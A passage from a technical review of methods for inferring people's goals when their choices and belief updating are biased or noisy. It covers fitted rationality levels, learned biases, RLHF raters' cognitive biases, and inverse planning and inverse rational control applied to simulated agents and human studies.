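The guarantee may be too loose to be useful even where it holds. If a person is wrong about what actions do, the bound on the model's error is proportional to the size of the mistake divided by (1 − γ)². For the same mistake, the bound is 100 times as large when γ is 0.99 as when it is 0.9.

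The simulations were more encouraging than the bound. Hong and colleagues tested short-sightedness and false beliefs about movement in three grids, and false beliefs about engine power in a game about landing a spacecraft. In every test, small errors in the human model came with small errors in the inferred goal. They then recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer each player's intended landing site, which the researchers knew. The inferred site became more accurate as the researchers made the observer's model more like the players' behaviour.

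This is useful evidence from real people, but the better models were blends of ideal play and a program trained to imitate the same players. The test therefore shows that bringing the model closer to how people actually play improves goal inference, but not that a psychologist's best theory would be close enough.

### Fitting the noise level

A simpler remedy is to keep the noisy-rational model but estimate β for each person instead of assuming a standard value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* by first giving people a known goal and measuring how reliably they pursued it.

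They found that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If someone picks an option that is one unit worse than another by their own values, the probability of that choice under their true reward function is at most 37 percent with an assumed β of 1, but at most 0.7 percent with a β of 5. An observer who assumes the higher value will nearly rule out the true reward function after one such mistake, whereas assuming too low a β only slows learning.

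With plenty of data, a wrong β may matter less. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that if the person really is noisy-rational, a wrong noise level only multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant. For example, if the person's β is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the observer infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, but in the right proportions. Ghosal and colleagues' observers inferred each goal from only five pieces of feedback, so overconfidence could matter more.

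Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases. In simulations, it improved inference about people who were short-sighted or who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It did not help with optimists. The best β for an optimist varied with the goal, and when the optimism was strong, no combination of noise and reward function described the behaviour well. Even where fitting helped, an observer with the correct model of the bias often did much better.

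Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people in a grid with slippery controls. Fitting β improved inference from the participants' attempts to steer, but made little difference to inference from their comparisons of two routes, because they made few mistakes when comparing.

When a person underinfers, fitting β can hide the observer's error, because the observer can predict the person's choices perfectly and still infer the wrong goal, as in the act-or-decline model.

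### Learning the bias from data

An observer could also try to learn how a person plans without specifying any bias in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict a simulated person's actions from a map and a reward function. They then searched for the reward function with which the network best predicted the person's actions on a new map.

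Any behaviour fits any goal if the planner is flexible enough, so the method needed a further assumption. One version learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known goals. The other had no known goals, and instead adjusted a network that was first trained to imitate a perfect planner. Without that initial training, this version recovered only 3 percent of the available reward.

The table shows how much of the maximum reward a planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goal. An overconfident person overestimates the chance that an action will have its most likely effect, and an underconfident person underestimates it.

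| Simulated person | Assumed perfect | Assumed noisy-rational | Learned, some goals known | Learned, no goals known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 88% | 71% | 82% | 87% |
| Overconfident and noisy | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% |
| Underconfident and noisy | 87% | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| Average of all 12 types | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% |

On average, learning the bias worked better than either fixed assumption. But much of the advantage came from noisy people whose preferences changed over time. For them, known goals raised the result from about 76 to nearly 99 percent. For noisy people with mistaken beliefs, the learned models did little better than assuming noisy rationality, and sometimes did worse.

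The neural network was also a poor planner. When the simulated person acted optimally, an observer with an exact planning equation recovered 98 percent of the reward, while one with a learned planner recovered about 87 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of flexibility. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to predict the reward function directly from behaviour that may be suboptimal in any way. This avoids running a learned planner in reverse, but training still requires examples with known goals.

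### Language models as judges of bias

Newer work uses language models to recognise biases that researchers previously had to specify for the observer. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that proposes a model of an agent's beliefs and goals, tests it against the agent's behaviour and revises it. This could reduce the risk of relying on a single wrong model of the person, although the benchmarks it uses consist of questions about mental states and don't deliberately introduce a known updating error.

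Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers. They had a language model estimate how likely each comparison was to reflect a cognitive bias. The more likely a bias seemed, the lower the β they gave the comparison, and the less that comparison affected the reward function's scores for answers.

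The test used about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases, with simulated raters who often chose the biased answer. The table shows how often the language model gave the correct answer after training with these raters. Before training, it did so 42 percent of the time.

| Ratings that favour the biased answer | Fixed β | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 in 4 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 in 6 | 2% | 54% |

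Changing a fixed β could not have solved the problem. If three in four ratings favour the biased answer, that answer scores higher at any β, because β only scales the gap between the two scores. The correct answer can score higher only if its ratings have more than three times the β of the others.

The method worked only when the judge could recognise the bias. For 21 types of bias, the judge was right more than 85 percent of the time, and the share of correct answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For four other types, the judge did little better than chance, and the gain was at most one percentage point.

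A smaller dataset of 205 questions covered biases including base-rate neglect and insensitivity to sample size. On this dataset, 49 percent of the method's answers were correct, compared with about 10 percent for a fixed β. However, the test had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

These results are an advance on using one noise level for everyone, but the task is easier than inferring a private goal because each question had a correct answer, which a language model may recognise. How much a doctor should fear missing a disease has no correct answer, and a judge who saw only one treatment decision could not tell whether that fear or base-rate neglect caused it. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding people's stated preferences risks paternalism. Their method also discards biased ratings instead of interpreting them,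 so it loses the extra information that *Human irrationality* found in biased behaviour.

Language models may be poor at inferring human preferences. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that they treat human behaviour as evidence of what is preferable even when it is not. One of its experiments gives them people's currency preferences, which conflict with what the currencies are worth. The paper suggests that training a model on scientific accounts of a bias could make it more likely to show that bias, even though the accounts clearly describe it as a bias.

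### What raters believe about an AI agent

Human raters can also have mistaken beliefs about the system they are helping to train. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar and colleagues argue that people judge an action partly by what they expect the agent to do next. For example, a short drive along a cliff is a good choice if the driver is skilled but a terrible one otherwise. A rater who prefers the cliff road may therefore care little about safety, or may just be very confident in the driver.

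In their model, the rater compares two clips by adding up the advantage of each action, which is how much better it is than what the agent would usually do in the same situation. The rater calculates this advantage from a belief about the agent's abilities. Suppose a risky move leads to a position where the agent will win or lose ten points, and a safe move leads to zero. The risky move is worth making only if the agent would win more than half the time. A rater who overestimates the agent will recommend the risky move, and training may then teach the agent to make it.

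Dandekar and colleagues simulated this in a grid with a goal and two cliffs. When half of the agent's moves were subject to random error, the trained agent scored an average of −7.4 if the rater knew the error rate and −10.9 if the rater thought it was one tenth. But accurate beliefs did not always give the best result. When the error rate was one tenth, the agent scored 1.5 if the rater knew this and 3.1 if the rater thought the agent never erred.

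They then tested whether beliefs about an agent affect real people's ratings. They recruited 259 people and analysed data from 138 after attention checks and balancing the groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which a car drove legally, either faster or more cautiously.

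People who had seen the crashes preferred caution more than people who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would be more cautious about 65 percent of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so it is uncertain how large the effect is among ordinary ratings.

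The study randomly assigned participants to videos, so the groups presumably cared about safety equally at the start. An observer who ignored their beliefs about the car would conclude that the crash group valued safety more. The study did not measure how large that error would be, or whether participants updated their beliefs by the right amount after one video. Someone who overreacted to the crash would look more safety-conscious than someone who underreacted, even if both valued safety equally.

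### The missing tests of learning from evidence

Few of the planted biases affect how people learn from observations. Many change how people value rewards, how far ahead they plan or how noisily they choose. The biases that distort beliefs, such as optimism, overconfidence and the illusion of control, mostly change where a person expects an action to lead, not how they update that expectation after an observation. In most of the test environments, the person always knows where they are, so there is no updating to distort.

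*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows that if an observer knows what a person's actions do and assumes that the person knows too, the inferred reward function mixes the person's goals with their false beliefs about those actions. In its example, the observer infers a high reward for moving left from the leftmost cell, although the move achieves nothing and is penalized. This result does not show how well an observer would infer the goals of someone who understands their actions but underreacts to evidence.

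*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) comes closer, using a simulated person who forgets. In its maze, the person sees an object in one room and must then go to the matching end of a corridor, but may forget the object at each step. Those with poor memories go back to check, while those with no memory guess without looking. An observer that already knew the person's goal estimated the chance of forgetting to within 0.01 on average after 100 steps. An observer that didn't know the goal might think that someone who kept going back to check liked the room.

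Even this test could not have detected underinference. The person sees the object perfectly, so seeing it has a probability of one under one hypothesis and zero under the other. An evidence weight of 0.5 would raise these probabilities to the power of 0.5, which leaves them unchanged. A test for underinference needs signals that are sometimes wrong.

A few studies consider people who are still learning. Hong and colleagues simulated players who had not finished learning to land the spacecraft, and again found that small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred goal. The earlier *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a robot helping someone who discovers their preferences by trying options, and tests what happens if the robot misunderstands how they learn. It finds that some people who would never settle on the best option alone can do so with a robot's help.

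In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what an observer can infer from a learner whose average loss from mistakes shrinks toward zero. The observer can find the best action by copying the learner's last action. If the learner loses 100 units to mistakes over 10,000 rounds, the observer loses at most 101. But the observer cannot reliably recover the full reward function, because a good learner may stop trying the alternatives before revealing how bad they are. If the learner is instead noisy-rational and its estimates converge on the truth, it keeps trying every option, and an observer who knows β can recover the rewards from how often it chooses each one.

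These guarantees could cover someone with an evidence weight of 0.5 and no base-rate neglect, who learns slowly but reaches the truth, but generally not someone who neglects base rates. That second person's beliefs never settle, and the average loss may not shrink to zero.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could assign people secret payoffs in Edwards's urn problem, let them bet after seeing some chips, and ask an observer to infer the payoffs from the bets. Because the researchers would know the true payoffs, as Hong and colleagues knew where the landing pad was, they could compare the accuracy of an observer who assumed the bettors followed Bayes' rule with that of one who allowed for underinference and base-rate neglect. They would still have to measure separately how much each person dislikes losing money.

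## Methods that estimate a person's beliefs along with their goals

An observer who doubts that someone follows Bayes' rule can treat the person's beliefs and biases as unknowns and estimate them together with the goal, instead of choosing another model in advance. Researchers have proposed several methods for this, most of which model the person as reasoning correctly from faulty inputs, such as a wrong prior or an unreliable memory. Few could represent someone who knows what the evidence means but gives it too little weight.

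### The common recipe

Psychologists call the general approach inverse planning. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* describes it as using a forward model to simulate how an approximately rational agent perceives, plans and acts, then inverting that model with Bayes' rule to infer the mental states that probably caused the agent's behaviour.

The diner from the first section illustrates the steps. The dark windows she saw should have lowered her confidence from 50 to 10 percent that the noodle shop was open, but she walked back to it anyway. Suppose an observer knows what she saw, but not how much she wanted noodles or how she updates her beliefs.

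The observer first writes a forward model with a parameter for each unknown. Here, a meal is worth either two or six times the trouble of the walk, and the person's evidence weight, c, is either 1 or 0.18. For each of the four combinations, the observer works out what the person would believe and how often she would go, assuming noisy-rational choice with a β of 1. The combinations start out equally likely, and after seeing her go, the observer updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule.

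| Value of a meal | Her c | Her belief that the shop is open | Chance that she goes | Observer's final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 31% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 40% | 45% | 23% |
| 6 | 1 | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.18 | 40% | 80% | 41% |

The observer is now 61 percent sure that she loves noodles and 64 percent sure that she underinfers. The two conclusions depend on each other, so if the observer learned that she follows Bayes' rule, the probability that she loves noodles would fall to 56 percent.

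The observer uses Bayes' rule to learn about the diner, but the method doesn't require the diner to use it. The forward model includes her updating rule, which can be any rule the observer chooses.

### False beliefs and temptation

Evans and colleagues apply this method to an agent that walks through a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. They estimate how much the agent likes each restaurant, which ones it thinks are open, how noisy its choices are and how impatient it is.

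Impatience takes the form of hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. If each step is a day and k is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the agent prefers $100 now. But it also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and will switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

This can produce odd routes. Suppose k is 1 per step, a doughnut is worth 4 and a vegetarian meal is worth 7. The doughnut shop is four steps away. The vegetarian café is six steps away if the agent walks past the doughnut shop, or seven by another route. At the start the doughnut is worth 0.8 and the café 1, so the agent sets out for the café by the shorter route. At the doughnut shop's door, the doughnut is worth 4 and the café, two steps further on, only 2.3. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee this change in values and eats a doughnut. A "sophisticated" agent foresees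 it and takes the longer route, by which the café is worth 0.875 at the start.

From the first walk, Evans and colleagues' method infers that the agent either chooses very erratically or is naive and likes the café more than the doughnut shop, but not by enough to resist temptation. If the second walk passes a noodle shop that has closed, the agent may have thought the shop was open, in which case it must have wanted noodles badly. If it knew the shop was closed, the walk reveals nothing about its taste for noodles.

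To check whether these inferences are sensible, Evans and colleagues compared them with people's. In one experiment, 120 people rated explanations of the two walks, and rated giving in to temptation and avoiding temptation highest. In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations of one walk or the other, without knowing whether the agent's beliefs were correct. For each walk, the three most common types of explanation were also the three most plausible according to the model.

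In the last experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, by the roundabout route. The model gave a 59 percent probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54 percent of the people thought it did. A model that didn't allow for the agent's impatience would infer a preference for doughnuts. But the 54 percent has a margin of error of 7 points, so people in general may be evenly split.

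Agreement with onlookers is also a limited test, because the agent was invented and the onlookers and the model could make the same mistakes about real people. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, made a larger comparison of the same kind. They showed 100 people a player collecting keys from closed boxes to unlock a gem. Participants judged which gem the player wanted and what the player thought was in each box. For example, a player who needs a blue key and walks past box 1 presumably thinks that box 1 has no blue key. The model's answers correlated at 0.93 with people's judgments about goals and 0.92 with their judgments about beliefs. A simpler model, which ignored the keys and assumed that players always move closer to the gem, correlated at only 0.17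 with the judgments about goals. But the player knew from the start what every box contained, so the experiment involved no belief updating, biased or otherwise.

Evans and colleagues model agents who always update by Bayes' rule but may start from a mistaken prior. Allowing for a mistaken prior can sometimes compensate for assuming the wrong updating rule. For example, the doctor who neglects base rates considers missed disease and needless treatment equally bad. Where one patient in ten is sick, this doctor starts treating when the test results favour disease by 3 to 1. An observer who allowed for a mistaken prior could explain this by supposing that the doctor thinks one patient in four is sick. That is false, since the doctor knows the true figure, but the observer would still infer the right goal. The same behaviour could also come from a doctor who updates correctly but fears missed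 disease more than needless treatment. To rule that out, the observer would have to watch the doctor in a clinic where the disease is rarer or more common.

### Good plans based on a wrong model

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when an animal performs a task badly, because it may not care much about the reward or may misunderstand the task. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) assume that the animal plans well and updates by Bayes' rule, but has the wrong parameters in its model of the world. They estimate those parameters along with the animal's costs and rewards.

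Their example is a simulated animal that forages from two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a coloured light on the box gives an unreliable clue to whether food is there. The animal can walk between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest. In the first box, food appears with probability 0.15 per step and disappears with probability 0.05, but the animal thinks these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Three steps after it has emptied the box, the chance of food is 37 percent, ignoring the light, but the animal thinks it is 44 percent. It will therefore tend to open the box too soon, and an observer who assumed that it knew the true rates might conclude that it hardly minds pressing the button.

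Wu and colleagues use expectation maximisation, which alternates between two calculations. They first work out what the animal probably believed at each moment, given their current guess at its figures and costs. They then adjust the guess to make those beliefs and the observed actions more probable, and repeat both steps until the guess stops improving.

From 5,000 time steps, the method recovered the simulated animal's assumptions and the penalties it attached to actions fairly closely. The method overestimated both how plentiful the animal thought food was and how large a penalty it attached to pressing the button, and these errors apparently offset one another. A second simulated animal with the estimated values behaved much like the first, so the errors would be hard to detect from behaviour. Wu and colleagues say that more data would reduce such errors.

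The animal's updating rule is correct apart from some random drift in its beliefs, but wrong estimates of the light's reliability can produce the same behaviour as a wrong rule. The reddest light favours food by about 5 to 1. An animal that knew this but had an evidence weight of 0.5 would treat it as 2.25 to 1. A Bayesian animal that thought the light was less reliable would do the same, and with suitable estimates of reliability, the two would respond identically to every colour.

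Base-rate neglect can look like a belief that the world changes quickly. Someone who is 90 percent sure of something and has a prior weight, d, of 0.5 starts the next update from 75 percent. A Bayesian would do the same if they thought there was a 19 percent chance that the truth had switched since the last observation. From 99 percent, however, the person with base-rate neglect would drop to 91 percent and the Bayesian to 81 percent, so an observer could tell them apart when their beliefs are strong. An observer who only wants to infer the goal may not need to tell them apart if both explanations imply the same belief at the moment of choice.

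*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to smooth movement. In the task, a "firefly" blinks on the ground in a virtual world, and the agent has to steer to where it was and stop. There are no landmarks, so the agent must work out its position from how fast the ground seems to move. An agent that overestimates the noise in its vision will trust these observations too little.

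This is harder than the foraging task for two reasons. First, the observer cannot see what the agent saw, because the noise is in the agent's own senses. Kwon and colleagues deal with this by averaging over 50 imagined series of observations that fit the agent's movements. Second, the observer needs to know how an agent would steer under every possible set of assumptions, and solving the steering problem separately for each set would take too long. Kwon and colleagues therefore train a single neural network that takes the assumptions as an input and can quickly predict the behaviour of any agent in the family.

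The method accurately recovered the assumptions and rewards of simulated agents. Its general equations would allow other kinds of updating, but the version that Kwon and colleagues tested uses a standard approximation to Bayes' rule. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* develops a related method for experiments in which a person follows a target with a computer mouse. This method estimates how clearly the person sees the target, how much effort they are willing to make, and how their idea of the task differs from the real one.

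### Mistaken beliefs about a robot

People can also be wrong about another agent's abilities, as with the raters who had watched a simulated car crash. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for avoiding a living room with hardwood floors, and the robot may wrongly learn that the owner wants it to go in.

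Their method uses a person's ratings of a robot to estimate how much the person values each feature of a situation and what they think each of the robot's actions will do. It assumes that the person imagines how a good robot would act, given those beliefs, and rates the real robot by how closely it matches. If the person thinks a good robot would have made the real robot's three moves with probabilities of 90, 90 and 10 percent, the predicted rating is the geometric mean of these, 43 percent of the maximum.

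Gong and Zhang first tested this on simulated raters in a grid with one good corner and one bad one. Some raters thought the robot's "up" and "down" controls were reversed. Methods that assumed the raters understood the robot inferred nearly the opposite of the true preferences. The joint method recovered the right pattern, and its estimate of the reward was about half as far from the truth as theirs.

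They then tested it on real people. Participants rated a robot that fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. It could use an umbrella, but might then spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and another saw a robot on wheels, with 12 usable responses in each group. The humanoid was less likely to spill, but the people who rated it expected more spills. They also said they cared more about the robot getting wet, rating this 3.67 out of 5, compared with 2.83 in the other group.

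From the ratings alone, the joint method inferred both differences in the right direction. A version that assumed correct beliefs inferred that people cared less about the humanoid getting wet. Someone who expects an umbrella to cause spills may rate its use low even if they want the robot to stay dry. The result is useful evidence because the preferences were the participants' own, and Gong and Zhang had asked about them directly. But the groups were small, and the test checked only which group cared more, not by how much.

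The method holds the rater's belief about the robot fixed, so it doesn't model updating. Gong and Zhang showed each participant only seven examples of the robot's behaviour, partly to limit how much people would learn. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour cannot reveal a goal if the observer doesn't know how the agent plans. Gong and Zhang reply that the proof doesn't apply when the observer assumes a particular way of planning, as they do, but they accept that more than one combination of goals and beliefs may still fit the ratings.

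### People who are still learning

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, use a person's learning as evidence of their preferences, whereas Gong and Zhang tried to limit learning. Suppose someone has two buttons, and each gives an apple or a banana at random. A person who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A person who is still learning may press a button, get an apple and press the same button again. This suggests that they like apples, even though the choice of button made no difference.

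For each possible goal, Giles and Chan's observer calculates how rewarding the person's experiences so far would have been, how those experiences would have changed the person's estimates of each action, and how probable the next action would then be.

In simulations on a grid with 25 possible goals, learners revealed more about their goals than experienced agents did when choices were noisy, and less when choices were nearly optimal. The observer did badly if it assumed that a learner had nothing left to learn. After 181 attempts at the task, it gave the true goal a probability only slightly above the initial 4 percent. Assuming the wrong learning rule did less harm. In one case, the observer gave the true goal a probability of at least 20 percent under most of the learning rules it could assume.

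The learners in these simulations keep a running estimate of how good each action is, rather than using Bayes' rule. They move the estimate toward each new result, by smaller amounts as they gain experience. The observer could replace this with a biased rule that, for example, changes the estimates more after good results than after bad ones. But the observer has to choose the rule in advance, because the method estimates only the goal.

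### Estimating the bias when the goal is known

Some researchers instead specify the goal and estimate the bias. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) argues that this suits medicine, where an investigator can often say roughly how much a right or wrong diagnosis should matter and wants to know how far doctors fall short of that standard.

In one simulation, a doctor can keep ordering tests that are right 70 percent of the time, or stop and give a diagnosis. Each test subtracts 1 from the doctor's reward, a correct diagnosis adds 10, and a wrong one subtracts 36. An unbiased doctor who starts from even odds stops after three positive tests, when the chance of disease is 93 percent. Two biased doctors stop after two positive tests, when the chance is 84 percent. One overestimates the tests' accuracy and overreacts to the results, while the other reads them correctly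 but is content with less evidence.

Ordinary goal inference cannot distinguish the two biased doctors. It estimates that a wrong diagnosis is 2.7 times as bad for the first doctor as a right one is good, and 2.6 times as bad for the second, but the true figure for both is 3.6. When given the true figure, Jarrett and colleagues' method correctly identified which bias each doctor had.

The doctor overreacts by applying Bayes' rule to a distorted idea of how accurate the tests are, so the error is again in the inputs. Unlike a fixed wrong belief, this distortion can change with the doctor's current opinion and next action. Jarrett and colleagues link their second bias to base-rate neglect and confirmation bias, but in this example it affects when the doctor stops testing, not how the doctor reads the evidence.

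The researchers also applied the method to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. Clinicians appeared optimistic about the value of tests overall, but almost neutral with women, patients over 75 and carriers of a gene that raises the risk. This result can't be checked, because nobody knows the clinicians' real biases. It also depends on the goal the researchers specified, which gave a penalty of 1 for a brain scan and a reward of 2.5 for becoming more than 90 percent certain. If clinicians cared more about certainty with some patients than with others, that could show up in the results as a difference in optimism.

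### A person who forgets

Zhu and colleagues also assume the goal is known, but their agent's beliefs become inaccurate because its memories decay. Someone who has forgotten where they put their phone may look in the wrong places, but their search may still be sensible given what they remember.

The agent keeps a record of everything it has seen and done. At each step, a forgetting process may alter any part of the record, including old entries. The agent then applies Bayes' rule to what remains:

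belief = p( current state | remembered observations, remembered actions )

The agent treats the record as accurate. Because a memory can change long after the event, the agent cannot discard its history as it would in an ordinary POMDP, and must recompute its belief from the whole record each time. Its choices are noisily rational and follow a policy it has learned for its own level of forgetfulness.

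In the maze test, the agent has to remember an object from one room until it reaches the matching end of a corridor. At every step, it loses each stored sighting with probability θ. If θ is 0.4, a single sighting has a 13 percent chance of surviving four steps, and the chance that at least one of three sightings survives that long is 34 percent. This is why moderately forgetful agents learned to look at the object several times before leaving.

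An observer has to estimate θ and also keep track of what the agent currently remembers. Zhu and colleagues do this with a nested particle filter. A particle is one guess about something hidden, with a weight that shows how plausible it is. Each outer particle is a guess at θ, and has its own set of inner particles, which are guesses at the contents of the agent's memory. After each action, the filter does the following:

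1. It adds the latest observation to every guessed memory and applies the forgetting process, using the θ that the memory belongs to.
2. It works out what the agent would believe with each of these memories.
3. It looks up how probable the agent's actual action would be, given that belief.
4. It raises the weight of the memories that made the action probable, and of the values of θ whose memories did so on average.

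Suppose θ is either 0 or 0.7, with both equally likely at first, and the agent turns back toward the room when it is halfway down the corridor. If θ is 0, the agent must remember the object, and would turn back only 2 percent of the time. If θ is 0.7, suppose that three quarters of the guessed memories have lost the object, and that an agent with such a memory would turn back 80 percent of the time. Averaged over all the guessed memories, the probability of turning back is then about 60 percent. After the agent turns back, the filter therefore assigns a 97 percent probability to θ being 0.7. If θ is 0.7, the agent has almost certainly forgotten the object, so this one action is evidence about both its general forgetfulness and its present state of mind.

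An exact calculation over every possible history would soon be impossible, because the number of calculations grows faster than exponentially with the number of steps. The filter's computation at each step grows only in proportion to the number of steps so far, the number of particles and the number of possible maze states.

Across agents with 11 different values of θ, the average error in the estimate had fallen by 90 percent after 45 steps and by 95 percent after 78. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze. Different values of θ can produce similar behaviour, and when the true value was 0.4, 0.6 was also plausible under the filter's early estimates. Estimates also improved more slowly when the agent's choices were very noisy.

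However, the observer was given the layout of the maze, everything the agent saw, and the way forgetting works apart from its rate. The true rate was always one of the 11 candidate values. Most importantly, the reward was built into the observer, because Zhu and colleagues had trained a policy for each value of θ on that reward before the test. All the agents were simulated, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real memory is probably more complicated.

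### Help for a forgetful user

Zhu and colleagues then used the filter to guide a simulated assistant. The assistant knew which end of the corridor was correct but had to infer how forgetful the user was. At each step it could do nothing, remind the user of something they had seen, or suggest a move. Reminders carried a small penalty and suggestions a larger one. Users always believed reminders but followed a suggested move only if they were unsure what to do.

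The assistant learned to leave users alone if their θ was 0.3 or less. It gave more hints of both kinds to users with a θ between 0.4 and 0.8, often just before they had to choose an end of the corridor. Users with a θ of 0.9 or more would probably forget a reminder at once, so the assistant relied more on telling them where to go. The assistant's success depended partly on users reacting to hints exactly as the designers had assumed.

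Forgetting and base-rate neglect can both reduce the average weight a person gives to older signals. Suppose signals are sometimes wrong, unlike the sightings in the maze, and forgotten ones leave no trace. If the chance of forgetting a signal is 0.5 per step, a signal from three steps ago has a one in eight chance of surviving, so its average weight is an eighth of its true value. Someone with c = 1 and d = 0.5 would give it that weight every time. An assistant that saw only the average behaviour might confuse the two people and offer reminders to both. Reminders would restore the forgetful person's confidence, but would be less useful to someone who remembers every signal and discounts the conclusion they drew from it.

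### Comparing the methods

The methods differ most in how they allow beliefs to go wrong and in whether they infer the goal at all.

| Method | Infers the goal? | How the person updates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Yes | Bayes' rule, from a possibly wrong prior | People's judgments of an invented agent |
| Ying and colleagues | Yes | No errors, since the agent knows everything | People's judgments of an invented agent |
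| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Bayes' rule, with wrong figures for the task | Simulated agent |
| Kwon and colleagues | Yes | Nearly Bayes' rule, with wrong figures for the task | Simulated agents |
| Gong and Zhang | Yes | No updating | Simulated raters and 24 people |
| Giles and Chan | Yes | A learning rule the observer chooses | Simulated agents |
| Jarrett and colleagues | No | Bayes' rule, with a distorted idea of the tests | Simulated doctors; patient records with no known answer |
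| Zhu and colleagues | No | Bayes' rule, on a faulty memory | Simulated agents |

Only Gong and Zhang compared inferred goals with what real people said they wanted. A method must work on simulated agents, but in these simulations the observer usually has the right kind of model and only needs to estimate its parameters. Real people may not fit any of the models the observer considers.

The computation needed grows quickly with the number of unknowns. Evans and colleagues check every combination of parameters on a grid, which is exact but practical only for small problems. Six parameters with ten values each give a million combinations. Zhu and colleagues needed 11 policies for one goal. With 64 candidate goals, as in the simulations in *Human irrationality*, they would need 704. Kwon and colleagues train a single network instead of a separate policy for each combination, but that network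 has to learn the policies for all the combinations well.

Another approach assumes less about the person. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* describes an agent by a few internal states and the rules for moving between them, without requiring those states to be Bayesian beliefs. In one test, an agent kept a running total of the digits it saw and chose its next action by whether the total was odd or even. A model with three internal states, learned from 50 sequences of 100 steps, reproduced the agent's decisions perfectly without any information about how the agent or its environment worked. Such a model could capture a biased updating rule that nobody had thought of. But an observer would still need an assumption about goals, because knowing how someone turns observations into actions does not reveal what they want.

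For simple decisions, the exponent rule would be easy to add to the recipe, because there is no planning problem. The observer would treat c and d as unknowns, as in the diner's table, and would mainly need to see choices that separate their effects from those of the goal.

Choices at different stakes can help distinguish underreaction to evidence from loss aversion. Suppose the possible loss is nine times the possible gain. An investor who starts from even odds, underreacts to evidence with a c of 0.5, and weighs gains and losses equally needs evidence of 81 to 1 before investing. A Bayesian who starts from the same odds but weighs losses three times as heavily as gains needs only 27 to 1.

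Suppose an investor fits one of these two descriptions. She gets 20 chances to invest at these stakes, each with evidence of 47 to 1, and takes nine of them. If the noise is on the log odds with a β of 1, and the descriptions started out equally likely, the observer should be 80 percent sure that she underinfers. But if her β would be only 0.5 under the Bayesian description, the observer should be 64 percent sure. A practical method would therefore also have to estimate her noise, using choices at several stakes.
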